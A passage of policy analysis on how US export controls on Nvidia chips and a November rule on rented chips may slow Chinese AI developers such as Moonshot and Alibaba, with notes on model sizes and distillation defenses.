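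Bloomberg Intelligence sees the influence of the controls in how the models differ: access to Nvidia's chips let American companies push performance at higher cost, while Chinese companies chose smaller, more efficient models. That fits GLM-5.2 fairly well, but K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model anyone had released. The Economist's article says the controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power for training, so they rely more on post-training. This is plausible, but the article does not estimate how many months the shortage sets them back.

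A lag in months also describes only the best model and leaves out how many copies of it a country can run.

The November rule on rented chips can't explain that month's wide gap, because Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October. Better evidence may come in 2027 if the rule cuts off developers that depend on rented chips, such as Moonshot, while those with large stockpiles, such as Alibaba, can continue. If Moonshot's models then fell behind Alibaba's, the loss of chips would be a likely cause. The new defenses against distillation could also be a cause, because they came at about the same time and Moonshot may have depended on distillation more than Alibaba did.
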